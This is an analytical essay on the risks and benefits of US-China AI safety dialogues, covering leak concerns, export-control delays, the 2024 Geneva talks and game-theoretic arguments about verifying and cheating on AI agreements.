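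Three of the eight founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association are universities or research institutes: Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng is a professor. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, classes BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, as state-backed laboratories. The other two members are think tanks with government affiliations. Several groups seem to have bid in 2024 to become China's AI safety institute, and forming a network spared the government from choosing among them.

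The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), one of two think tanks among the eight members, is the most awkward member for defenders of engagement. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of its arms serves the military industry and, by its own description, offers testing services and helps turn military-civilian innovations into products. This self-description is firmer evidence of a military tie than the unsupported sentence about BAAI. However, CCID has little to do with AI, and Singer and colleagues could only guess that its role might be administrative support or advocating for industrial development. No IDAIS signatory lists CCID as an affiliation.

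Fu Ying, who announced CnAISDA in Paris, wrote that it had government support, but it is unclear from which part of the government. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. They think Beijing's motive was largely to take part in global discussions, although the experts themselves seem sincerely worried about catastrophe. The Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English name. A Western institute considering joint tests with CnAISDA would want to know which ministry backs it and whether that ministry has any power over Chinese AI companies.

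### The study of joint papers

Critics of scientific ties with China can also cite a count of joint papers, although it covers research in general rather than safety dialogues. On 8 December 2025, Strategy Risks published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* with the Human Rights Foundation, a New York non-profit that funded it. The researchers searched tens of thousands of publications, grant records and institutional documents from 2020 to 2025, according to The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). They focused on two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI).

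The two laboratories published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, roughly 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025). Fox News and The Spectator described the 3,000 as papers written with Western researchers, but the Human Rights Foundation's press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), gives the figure for "overseas researchers", who need not all be Western.

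Strategy Risks also counted how often the papers it studied acknowledged public funding. Those papers acknowledged the US National Science Foundation 106 times. Papers from SAIRI acknowledged the foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. In Britain, a $13 million public grant went to a University of Bath programme that listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner and worked on recognising people by their walk.

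The evidence of the laboratories' state and military ties is stronger than the evidence of how the joint papers benefited them. SAIRI's director since 2020, Lu Jun, comes from China Electronics Technology Group, the defence conglomerate that built the policing platform behind mass detentions in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab has partnerships with six institutes of the Chinese armed forces. But a joint paper is evidence of contact, and the harm depends on what the partner does with the result. One of the study's examples is AlphaTracker, a tool for analysing animal behaviour. Strategy Risks argues that the same techniques could track people in a crowd, which is plausible but is not evidence that anyone has used AlphaTracker that way.

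SAIRI, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded in 2018, is easy to confuse with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a separate institution that co-hosted the Shanghai meeting of IDAIS. Neither SAIRI nor Zhejiang Lab belongs to CnAISDA, and no IDAIS signatory lists either as an affiliation.

Another study, reported in California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds*, used a stricter test of military ties, counting only collaborations with 45 laboratories that Beijing acknowledges as key defence laboratories. Staff at one, a metallurgy laboratory in Changsha, wrote 285 articles with American researchers in five years. Strider, a private intelligence company, found that more than 500 American institutions had published with researchers affiliated with the Chinese military, and that such work had declined only modestly since 2019.

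The dialogues are small compared with this collaboration. IDAIS has held four meetings and has fewer than fifty listed signatories. The joint papers are a better starting point for anyone mainly concerned about the Chinese military's access to Western science, but many American academics would resist restrictions even on these. More than 700 signed a letter against a bill to cut federal funding for researchers who work with Chinese military and intelligence bodies, and called international collaboration important when it is "responsible". Steven Kivelson, the Stanford physicist who organised the letter, said that any military use of his own field was so distant that secrecy made no sense.

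Strategy Risks reviewed about 30 AI ethics centres and found that only two had publicly condemned China's abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation blamed financial incentives and ties, but a centre may also keep quiet because the subject lies outside its work. Scientists in the dialogues who want Chinese colleagues to keep attending could also feel pressure not to criticise China.

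### Whether people close to the state can speak freely

Defenders of engagement usually accept that their Chinese counterparts are close to the state, and see this as the reason to talk to them. If they persuade Xue, their argument can reach the State Council. A scholar with no connections could speak more freely, but no official would have to listen. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts may already be influencing China's leaders. They point to an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, whose official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks" from AI. The timing is consistent with such influence, but the session also came soon after a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised people around the world, and the leaders had many other reasons to discuss AI.

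Critics reply that people in such positions cannot speak freely, so a Western listener can't tell whether they are giving their own views or following instructions. How freely they speak seems to depend on the subject. Speaking in Shanghai, Yao was as blunt about the risk of human extinction as almost any Western scientist. At the Sanders panel, Xue admitted weaknesses in Chinese regulation but did not mention censorship. Fu Ying, in the article that introduced CnAISDA, disagreed with Yoshua Bengio and defended the safety of open-source models. She may well believe this, but it is also a convenient view for a country whose companies lead in open models.

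These experts are fairly credible on whether AI systems deceive their makers, but much less so on what the Chinese military does with AI or whether Beijing would keep an agreement. Even a speaker who only repeats the official position can be useful, because foreign governments need to know what that position is. But a meeting with such speakers is partly contact with the Chinese state, and its organisers should say so when they publish a joint statement by "scientists".

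Western signatories also have employers, including Anthropic, but they face less risk if they disagree publicly. Several American researchers have resigned over safety disagreements with their companies and explained why to newspapers, whereas a Tsinghua dean who did the same over party policy would risk far more than losing a job.

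## Whether safety talks leak technology or intelligence

If anything said at a dialogue may reach Chinese intelligence, the harm depends on what the Western participants say. When Semafor asked senators about the AI dialogue that Washington planned after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and saw a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft". He did not say what Chinese officials would steal, or how. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, wanted more detail before making up his mind, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks.

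Blumenthal's warning covers only part of what a talk could give away. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) use "proliferation" for the spread of know-how that helps a rival build more dangerous AI, and "unintended capabilities disclosure" for the spread of information about how capable a country's AI already is. An engineer who explains an unpublished training method contributes to proliferation. The same engineer could disclose capabilities without giving any technical detail. If they mention that the company has started testing its next model for bioweapons knowledge, a listener may conclude that the model is now good enough to need the test.

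### How safety research can make AI more capable

Dual-use knowledge helps make AI safer but also makes it more capable or more useful as a weapon. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots. A model trained only to predict text continues whatever a user types and often ignores instructions, so developers have it write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model to predict how highly people would rate a new answer, then adjust the original model towards answers with high predicted ratings.

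What the model learns depends on what the raters reward. It learns to refuse requests for poison recipes if they mark such answers down, and becomes a better assistant and programmer for anyone who has it if they mark up clear and correct answers. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, adds that developers could use the method to instil freedom and equality, or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

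RLHF clearly shows that safety knowledge can be dual-use, but it is a poor example of what a seminar could leak today, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, six years before the first IDAIS meeting. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and cite a paper by a Peking University team for it. A leak that mattered would have to involve newer, unpublished work.

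Such a leak might come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, which safety researchers hope to use to check whether models are safe. According to RAND, its discoveries have in a few cases also inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. The new designs were no safer but more efficient, and efficiency helps developers who are short of advanced chips, as many in China are. Guest and Williams link interpretability work to models that can handle longer texts. Researchers can't easily predict which findings will have such uses, so an expert who intends to discuss only safety could still give something away.

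RAND also raises the worry that safety cooperation could increase danger even if no secrets leak, because the Chinese military might rely on AI for more important tasks once it was somewhat more dependable. The United States faced a similar problem in the Cold War with permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s it shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. But American officials later decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan, because they feared that a government with better control over its weapons would keep them closer to readiness and so raise the total danger.

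This is a serious objection, but it applies to anything that makes Chinese AI safer, not only to talks. Chinese engineers can read published safety research, so someone who found the objection decisive would also have to oppose publishing it. The objection's strength also depends on how much safer the system becomes. The worst case is a system that is reliable enough for a general to trust but could still fail and start a crisis.

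### Which topics are safer to share

Bucknall and colleagues try to identify which kinds of joint safety research are risky. They are not neutral about dialogue, since two work for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS, and another is Yoshua Bengio. But two others work at RAND, and the paper contains many reasons for caution.

They name four risks. Joint research could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities that a country would rather have to itself. It could help a rival catch up with the leader. It could reveal secrets about things other than AI, such as the weak points in a country's networks that researchers need to know to study AI cyberattacks. It could also let a rival do deliberate harm, for instance by building a backdoor, or secret way in, into software that both sides will use.

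The paper then assesses four areas of research against these risks and is most favourable to verification and protocols. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. Checking a claim the other side has already made reveals less than searching for new facts. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly set down what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The danger is political, because states and companies use international standards to favour their own industries.

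Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation is harder on infrastructure and evaluations. Infrastructure means shared software or computers for safety research, which a partner could tamper with or use to build more capable models. Evaluations measure what a model can do, and some come with techniques for getting the best performance out of it. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since improved their products by building in that instruction. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on evaluations, and they suggest testing for things like false or biased content, where the questions contain nothing sensitive.

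Three months earlier, in January 2025, RAND had suggested more simply that the United States might do best to avoid technical cooperation and keep to subjects such as risk management, incident reporting, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and the experience of running a safety institute. Both analyses favour protocols and are wary of evaluations, but they differ on verification, which is a technical subject.

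The table applies the four risks and RAND's line to two hypothetical proposals by American and Chinese scientists. The first is to share a method for checking compliance with an agreement between their governments not to train any model with more than a set amount of compute. The second is to exchange the questions they use to test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

| | Method for checking compute | Test questions about cyberattacks |
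|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Unlikely, since measuring a training run doesn't improve the model | Only indirectly, if developers start to compete for high scores |
| Helps the rival catch up | Little, if the check covers only claims that both sides already know | Yes, because the questions tell a developer how close its model is to being useful for attacks |
| Reveals other secrets | Possibly, if the method needs details of chips or lets inspectors into data centres | Probably, because good questions reflect what experts know about real attacks |
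| Allows deliberate harm | Yes, if a hidden flaw lets a cheat pass the check | Little from a list of questions, more from a joint test that gives access to a model |
| RAND's line | Technical, so better avoided | Technical, and a developer could train a model on it |

Both analyses weigh against sharing the test questions. The method for checking compute raises little concern on the four risks if both sides develop it openly and reward anyone who finds a flaw, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend. RAND's line would exclude it, although RAND's main reasons for caution hardly apply, because an engineer can't make a model more capable by learning how to count the compute that went into it. But the method is safe only as a design. Once someone builds it into chips or sends inspectors to a data centre, the inspectors may learn about the hardware and the security systems around it. RAND's line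 has the advantage that a professor can remember it during a conversation. Neither analysis measures how much a rival has gained from any actual exchange, so both are informed guesses.

More recent proposals are less cautious than RAND's. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks and how to organise red teams. He writes that neither side should share specialised knowledge in fields like biology or explain the prompts it uses to make models reveal sensitive data. He also wants American officials to prepare with the companies that build frontier AI, which know better than diplomats what would reveal a secret.

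*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, goes further. It proposes that the two sides exchange testing protocols, red-teaming techniques and methods of alignment, by which it means getting models to do what their users intend. RLHF is such a method, so the proposal includes the kind of knowledge that RAND was most worried about. The paper answers many objections to the talks but does not address this one.

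The subjects that governments most want to discuss are also among the most sensitive. For *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics by how feasible and how valuable talks on them would be. The highest-rated topics included the danger that models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues single out tests for this danger as a possible source of leaks. The poll was tiny, and Kimmel, a former diplomat, drew most of the participants from personal contacts. But Scott Bessent has much the same priorities, and said that the new dialogue would look for best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". That requires protecting model weights, which each side would have to discuss without revealing how it protects its own. Bucknall and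 colleagues think the two could agree on general standards while keeping their actual security measures confidential.

### Whether anything has leaked

There is no publicly documented case of a safety dialogue leaking technology or secrets to China. Blumenthal gave no example, and RAND and Bucknall and colleagues discuss what could pass between participants without describing anything that did.

The lack of a reported leak is some evidence that the talks have not caused one, since critics have had reason to look and, according to Kimmel, Concordia AI has counted twelve unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. But the evidence is weak. Most of the conversation takes place in private, a participant who has said too much has little reason to report it, and an intelligence agency that noticed might keep quiet. Travelling to a dialogue may also make participants easier to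 spy on, and a delegate's laptop in a Shanghai hotel may hold far more than the delegate would ever say in a meeting. Guest and Williams leave out the possibility of such spying but say that they would welcome research on it.

For the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans therefore had more to give away, but the Chinese officials were poorly placed to use technical hints. They were also there for another purpose, since Singer writes that the Chinese side wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to send experts to the next round. This would make the talks more useful, but it would also make an accidental disclosure more damaging.

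The clearest case of a Chinese institution asking for something valuable is a think tank's request for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so that they can repair software flaws before attackers find them. By July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

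The request for access to American models had a plausible defensive purpose. Chinese hospitals and banks run some of the same software as everyone else, and MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves. But a model that can find software vulnerabilities for defenders can find them for attackers too. Access would also allow distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. In September 2025, Anthropic had already cut off all companies with majority Chinese ownership, including their foreign operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). MacCarthy and Schonander think that sharing American models is now too toxic in Washington even to put on the agenda.

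Critics can reasonably take the episode as evidence that Chinese institutions will use friendly contact to ask for sensitive things. It is also evidence that a Western company can refuse, even if its researchers sign statements with Chinese scientists. But an open request for a famous model is easy to refuse, and companies may find it harder to notice when their answer to a polite technical question would supply the last missing detail.

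On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The evidence for this was unclear, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. Even if the suspicion was correct, it does little to support Blumenthal, because scientists at a safety dialogue don't get access to the models they discuss.

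Accusations about other routes are much more specific. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the White House has alleged that China runs industrial-scale distillation campaigns, and the chairs of two House committees have opened an investigation. MeriTalk also reported that one of the chairs, John Moolenaar, told the Commerce Department in a letter that Nvidia had given extensive technical support to the company behind DeepSeek. He said this help let the company get very high performance out of H800 chips, which are now under export controls. If he is right, Nvidia's engineers passed on, in the ordinary course of business, the sort of knowledge that critics fear safety researchers might accidentally reveal.

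Safety research also spreads through open publication. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Cancelling the dialogues would hardly affect any of these routes, or theft from laboratories.

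### What Washington learns

Information can also flow towards the West, and some former officials think this is the best reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue was "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow reported that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her work on export controls makes it hard to accuse her of indifference to leaks.

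Chu's argument is good for persuading hawks, but it has a drawback if Chinese officials are listening. Some Chinese analysts already suspect that joint evaluations would be a way to spy on their companies, and a former American official has recommended talks partly for their intelligence value. Beijing could respond by again sending diplomats who have no useful information to reveal.

The US can also learn about Chinese AI without talks. In May 2025, four months after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington, the leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to have the US AI Safety Institute study China's progress. Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, wanted the institute to compare Chinese models with American ones, look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, and help companies prevent theft, according to the House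 Select Committee on China's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025). One reason they gave was to avoid "strategic surprise." Two of China's strongest critics in Congress thus wanted to use the testing skills of an institute whose job was to promote AI safety for intelligence.

The institute could do most of this without meeting anyone from China, because the leading Chinese developers mostly publish their model weights. Some Chinese safety work is also public. Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Talks are more useful for learning what officials fear, which rules companies really follow, and what the government might do in an emergency. Brookings has long run an unofficial dialogue on AI and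 national security with Tsinghua University. Participants said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue had let them explore new issues before either government had fully worked out its position.

The United States could also learn from China's experience of regulating AI. RAND notes that all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some kind of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing. It thinks the United States might gain more on such non-technical matters than on technical safety, where American researchers were clearly ahead. If so, the safest topics for the United States to discuss may also be the ones it can learn most from.

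It is less clear whether the world is safer when rivals know more about each other's AI. Guest and Williams point out that a government that learns of a rival's weakness might attack it, or might act more boldly once it is surer of what it faces. But countries that overestimate each other may race harder than they need to. In one mathematical model of an AI race, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, while in a later one this happens only where a small lead makes winning much more likely. Many hawks believe a small lead in AI could be decisive, and if so, they have reason to worry about what each side reveals, including what Washington learns from Beijing.

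## Whether talks buy Beijing time or bind only one side

Critics argue that talks could hurt the West in two ways even if nobody gives away secrets. First, Washington may hold back chip controls and similar measures during talks to avoid upsetting Beijing, which gives Chinese companies more time to catch up. Second, an agreement to limit AI would restrain whichever government kept its word and reward the one that cheated. These arguments need different evidence, because talks can cause delay without producing an agreement, and a quickly negotiated agreement can still be one-sided.

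The harm from delay depends on what Washington would otherwise have done. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, estimates that the American lead is eight months and that much tighter export controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. If he is right, talks that kept Washington from tightening the controls would deprive it of at least ten months of additional lead. But he favours this policy, so the gain he forecasts may well be too high.

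### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. They met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the Americans, and their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout.

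McGuire, too, describes American experts facing Chinese diplomats, but according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Chinese delegation also included the science ministry, the main economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the ministry that oversees the technology industry. The think tank Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames both governments for relying on generalists and calls technical expertise "sorely lacking" in Geneva.

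Accounts of what was said at the talks agree more closely. The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and complained about misuse of AI by China. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance and protested against American restrictions. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, cites four attendees who said the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Neither government announced any agreement. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says expectations had been low.

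In August 2024, foreign minister Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. A government playing for time would have wanted that round, but it never took place. The only concrete result that year was the November statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. He attributes the slowness to suspicion, though it can also look like stalling. He told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

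Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested. He has a motive to blame his successors, but the Asia Society gives a similar explanation. The channel depended on diplomats and White House staff, and no agency with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them had taken it on, so it lapsed when the Biden administration left office. Washington seems at least as responsible as Beijing for the lapse, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese plan to prolong the talks.

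The United States kept restricting Chinese access to technology before and after the Geneva talks, which suggests that the talks did not buy Beijing time by delaying American measures. In the week before the meeting, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let American companies sell chips to Huawei, as Fortune (2024) reported. On 9 May it added 37 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, mainly for reasons related to quantum technology, aerospace and Russia's war in Ukraine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 37 PRC Entities to Entity List* (2024). In August, Sullivan agreed to a second round of talks, but at the same meeting he told Wang that Washington would keep acting to protect its advanced technology, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). New controls in December covered the specialised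 memory chips that AI needs, and Zhipu was added to the Entity List the following month.

A hawk could answer that the memory controls came too late because Chinese firms had already bought massive volumes of these chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* traces that gap to the 2022 and 2023 controls, which covered processors but largely omitted memory, so the gap opened before the two governments had met. McGuire, who was well placed to know whether the White House had postponed anything for the Geneva talks, mentions no such case. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment study also finds that Biden's team paired competition with diplomacy and did not regard dialogue as a concession.

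### The trade truce and the 2026 dialogue

There is much better evidence that Washington has held back since 2025, but it did so because of trade talks. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had told its export-control officials to avoid tough moves on China, partly to help Donald Trump get a meeting with Xi. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025), which carried the story, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. In October the United States agreed to wait a year before extending its restrictions to many affiliates of blacklisted companies. In return, Beijing postponed new limits on exports of rare earths, minerals the chip industry needs, according to Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025).

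Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reported in February that the administration had shelved several more measures before Trump's visit to Beijing, including limits on Chinese hardware in American data centres. One person quoted in The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* said that the Chinese understood stabilisation to mean "no more export controls". In June 2026, the Miami Herald carried a Reuters report on companies still waiting to be added to the Entity List. The Commerce Department had considered listing ChangXin Memory, China's top maker of memory chips, more than a year earlier.

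Talks with Beijing can postpone American action, and this is the hawks' strongest evidence. But AI safety cannot have caused delays that began in July 2025, because AI was not on the summit agenda until April 2026. Beijing won those delays by threatening the supply of rare earths, and it has no comparable threat to make in AI safety discussions.

The new dialogue is more exposed to this problem than Geneva was. It grew out of the trade negotiations, and Scott Bessent, who leads them, will also play an important part in managing the AI talks, according to the Asia Society. An official trying to protect both a trade truce and a safety dialogue has two reasons to put off an awkward listing. After the May summit, Trump first said that chip controls had not come up, then that they had and "something could happen on that", according to Fudan University. Trading chips for safety promises, which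 McGuire and Singer both reject, would be a bigger concession than delaying a listing. Yet the Commerce Department tightened Chinese firms' access to overseas data centres around the time of the Shenzhen summit in November, so the dialogue has not frozen the controls.

Delay doesn't always favour Beijing. Jay Kimmel, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports the hawks' view that slow negotiations preserve the status quo, which in some fields is what China wants. On chips, the status quo includes controls that Beijing wants lifted, so slow talks protect China only from additional controls. American companies also keep working while diplomats talk. Kimmel adds that both governments may find it convenient to talk and do nothing, either to have something to announce or to put off binding rules. Trump, who is reluctant to add guardrails, could want to put off rules as easily as Xi.

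### When an agreement binds only one side

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument about cheating. Suppose the two governments agree not to let AI systems develop their own successors without close human supervision. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is the American result.

| | China keeps the agreement | China cheats |
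|---|---|---|
| The US keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both governments keep the agreement, both are safer and get 3. If both cheat, they are racing again and get 1 each. If only one cheats, it gains a lead worth 4 and the other gets 0. China does better by cheating whatever the United States does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the Americans comply and 1 instead of 0 if they don't. An American government that sees this will refuse to sign. Beijing has the same reason not to trust Washington, so in this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 1 although both would prefer 3.

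Inspection can change the result. Let *p* be the chance that the honest government discovers the breach in time to resume its own work, so that both are racing and the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. The cheat's average payoff is then 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying if *p* is above one third. If the honest government can also punish the cheat, for instance with sanctions that take away 2 points, the average falls to 4 − 5*p*, and cheating is worse than complying if *p* is above one fifth.

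Higher stakes make cheating more attractive. If a secret lead in AI would be decisive, so that undetected cheating is worth 10 instead of 4, the average result of cheating is 10 − 9*p*. This is better than the 3 from keeping the agreement when the chance of detection is below seven ninths, or about 78%. The next table gives the cheat's average result in each case.

| Chance of detection in time | Modest lead, no punishment | Modest lead, punishment | Decisive lead, no punishment |
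|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 2.75 | 7.75 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 1.3 | −0.5 | 1.9 |

Weak inspection is enough if a few months' lead in AI is only a commercial advantage, but useless if that lead decides who dominates the century. Many hawks think the lead will be decisive, as do some of the people most worried about AI. People who expect AI to be that powerful have the strongest reason to want an agreement, but they also need the strictest inspection for it to work.

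Critics also claim that the two sides differ, whereas the first table treats them as identical. American companies face reporters, lawsuits and employees who resign in public. A Chinese laboratory working for the state can probably keep secrets better. If an American breach would be exposed four times in five and a Chinese one only once in five, then with a modest lead and no punishment, the expected value of cheating is 1.6 for the United States and 3.4 for China, so only China would gain from breaking the agreement.

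Defenders can question the 4 in the table. If secretly racing ahead might end with nobody in control of the system, the cheater runs that risk too, and cheating alone might be worth only 2. Each government then does best to comply as long as it expects the other to, even without inspectors. Max Tegmark used this reasoning at the Capitol panel. It holds only if both governments believe in the danger, and Sullivan thought Chinese officials in 2024 found loss of control "a bit abstract". He told the Los Angeles Times this May that their sense of urgency had since risen.

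### The arms-control precedents

Critics often cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned germ weapons but created no inspectorate. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, recounts that the Soviet Union began a massive secret programme immediately after signing. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992, so for about two decades there was almost no chance of detecting it in time.

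The convention is good evidence that a great power will sign a treaty and cheat when nobody can check. It is weaker evidence that a treaty holds back the honest party, because Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States would probably have gone without these weapons anyway. R Street's other example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, is better evidence of that. It limited battleships, and the countries that obeyed it had reorganised their fleets around its limits by the time Japan withdrew in 1934. But Japan withdrew openly, which gave its rivals a warning that a secret AI programme would not.

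Defenders of the talks prefer to cite nuclear treaties that included inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and their inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the destruction. In 2014, after those inspections had ended, Washington accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it withdrew in 2019. The treaty worked for a long time between governments that distrusted each other, but detecting a violation did not bring Russia back into compliance.

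The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 may be a better guide for AI. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

The cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi made in 2015 prohibited both governments from stealing trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies, and Kimmel points out that neither trusts the other to judge intent. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that favours talks, accepts that Beijing's poor record on that deal calls for vigilance.

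McGuire, who also handled arms control with Russia at the State Department, doubts that the Cold War record applies to China. Beijing has long refused substantive arms control with Washington, and its military strategists think Soviet concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He argues that American and Soviet negotiators made no progress until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience.

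It is also unclear what AI inspectors would count. R Street thinks a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it. Sullivan, who wants more talks, concedes that counting algorithms is much harder than counting warheads. Martin and Kelly (2026) disagree in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Training compute looks like the most promising thing to measure because it leaves physical traces in chips and data centres, but measuring it would not show whether humans supervise the work.

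Promises are hard to verify without inspecting a model's weights, code and training data, and Chinese officials might refuse that access. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts regard such inspection as a red line. They also doubt that American commitments would survive Congress or the next election, and the Trump administration's decision to drop Biden's AI dialogue gives them a recent example.

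### Between refusing to talk and signing a treaty

R Street concludes that the two governments should talk but not sign anything. It supports voluntary norms and crisis channels, citing the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model. It worries that Treasury officials who need something to show after a summit will agree to binding limits on a technology they don't understand. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September fits this advice because it does not limit anyone's models.

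If the governments sign nothing, neither risks complying alone, but they also give up the payoff of 3 that each could get in the first table. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose negotiating limits. They want each government to share its practices and take the safety measures it thinks worthwhile regardless of what the other does. Their model is the 2024 nuclear statement, in which neither side's policy depended on the other's. This approach is sensible for measures that neither side wants to evade, such as protecting a model from terrorists, but it can't help where restraint means giving up an advantage.

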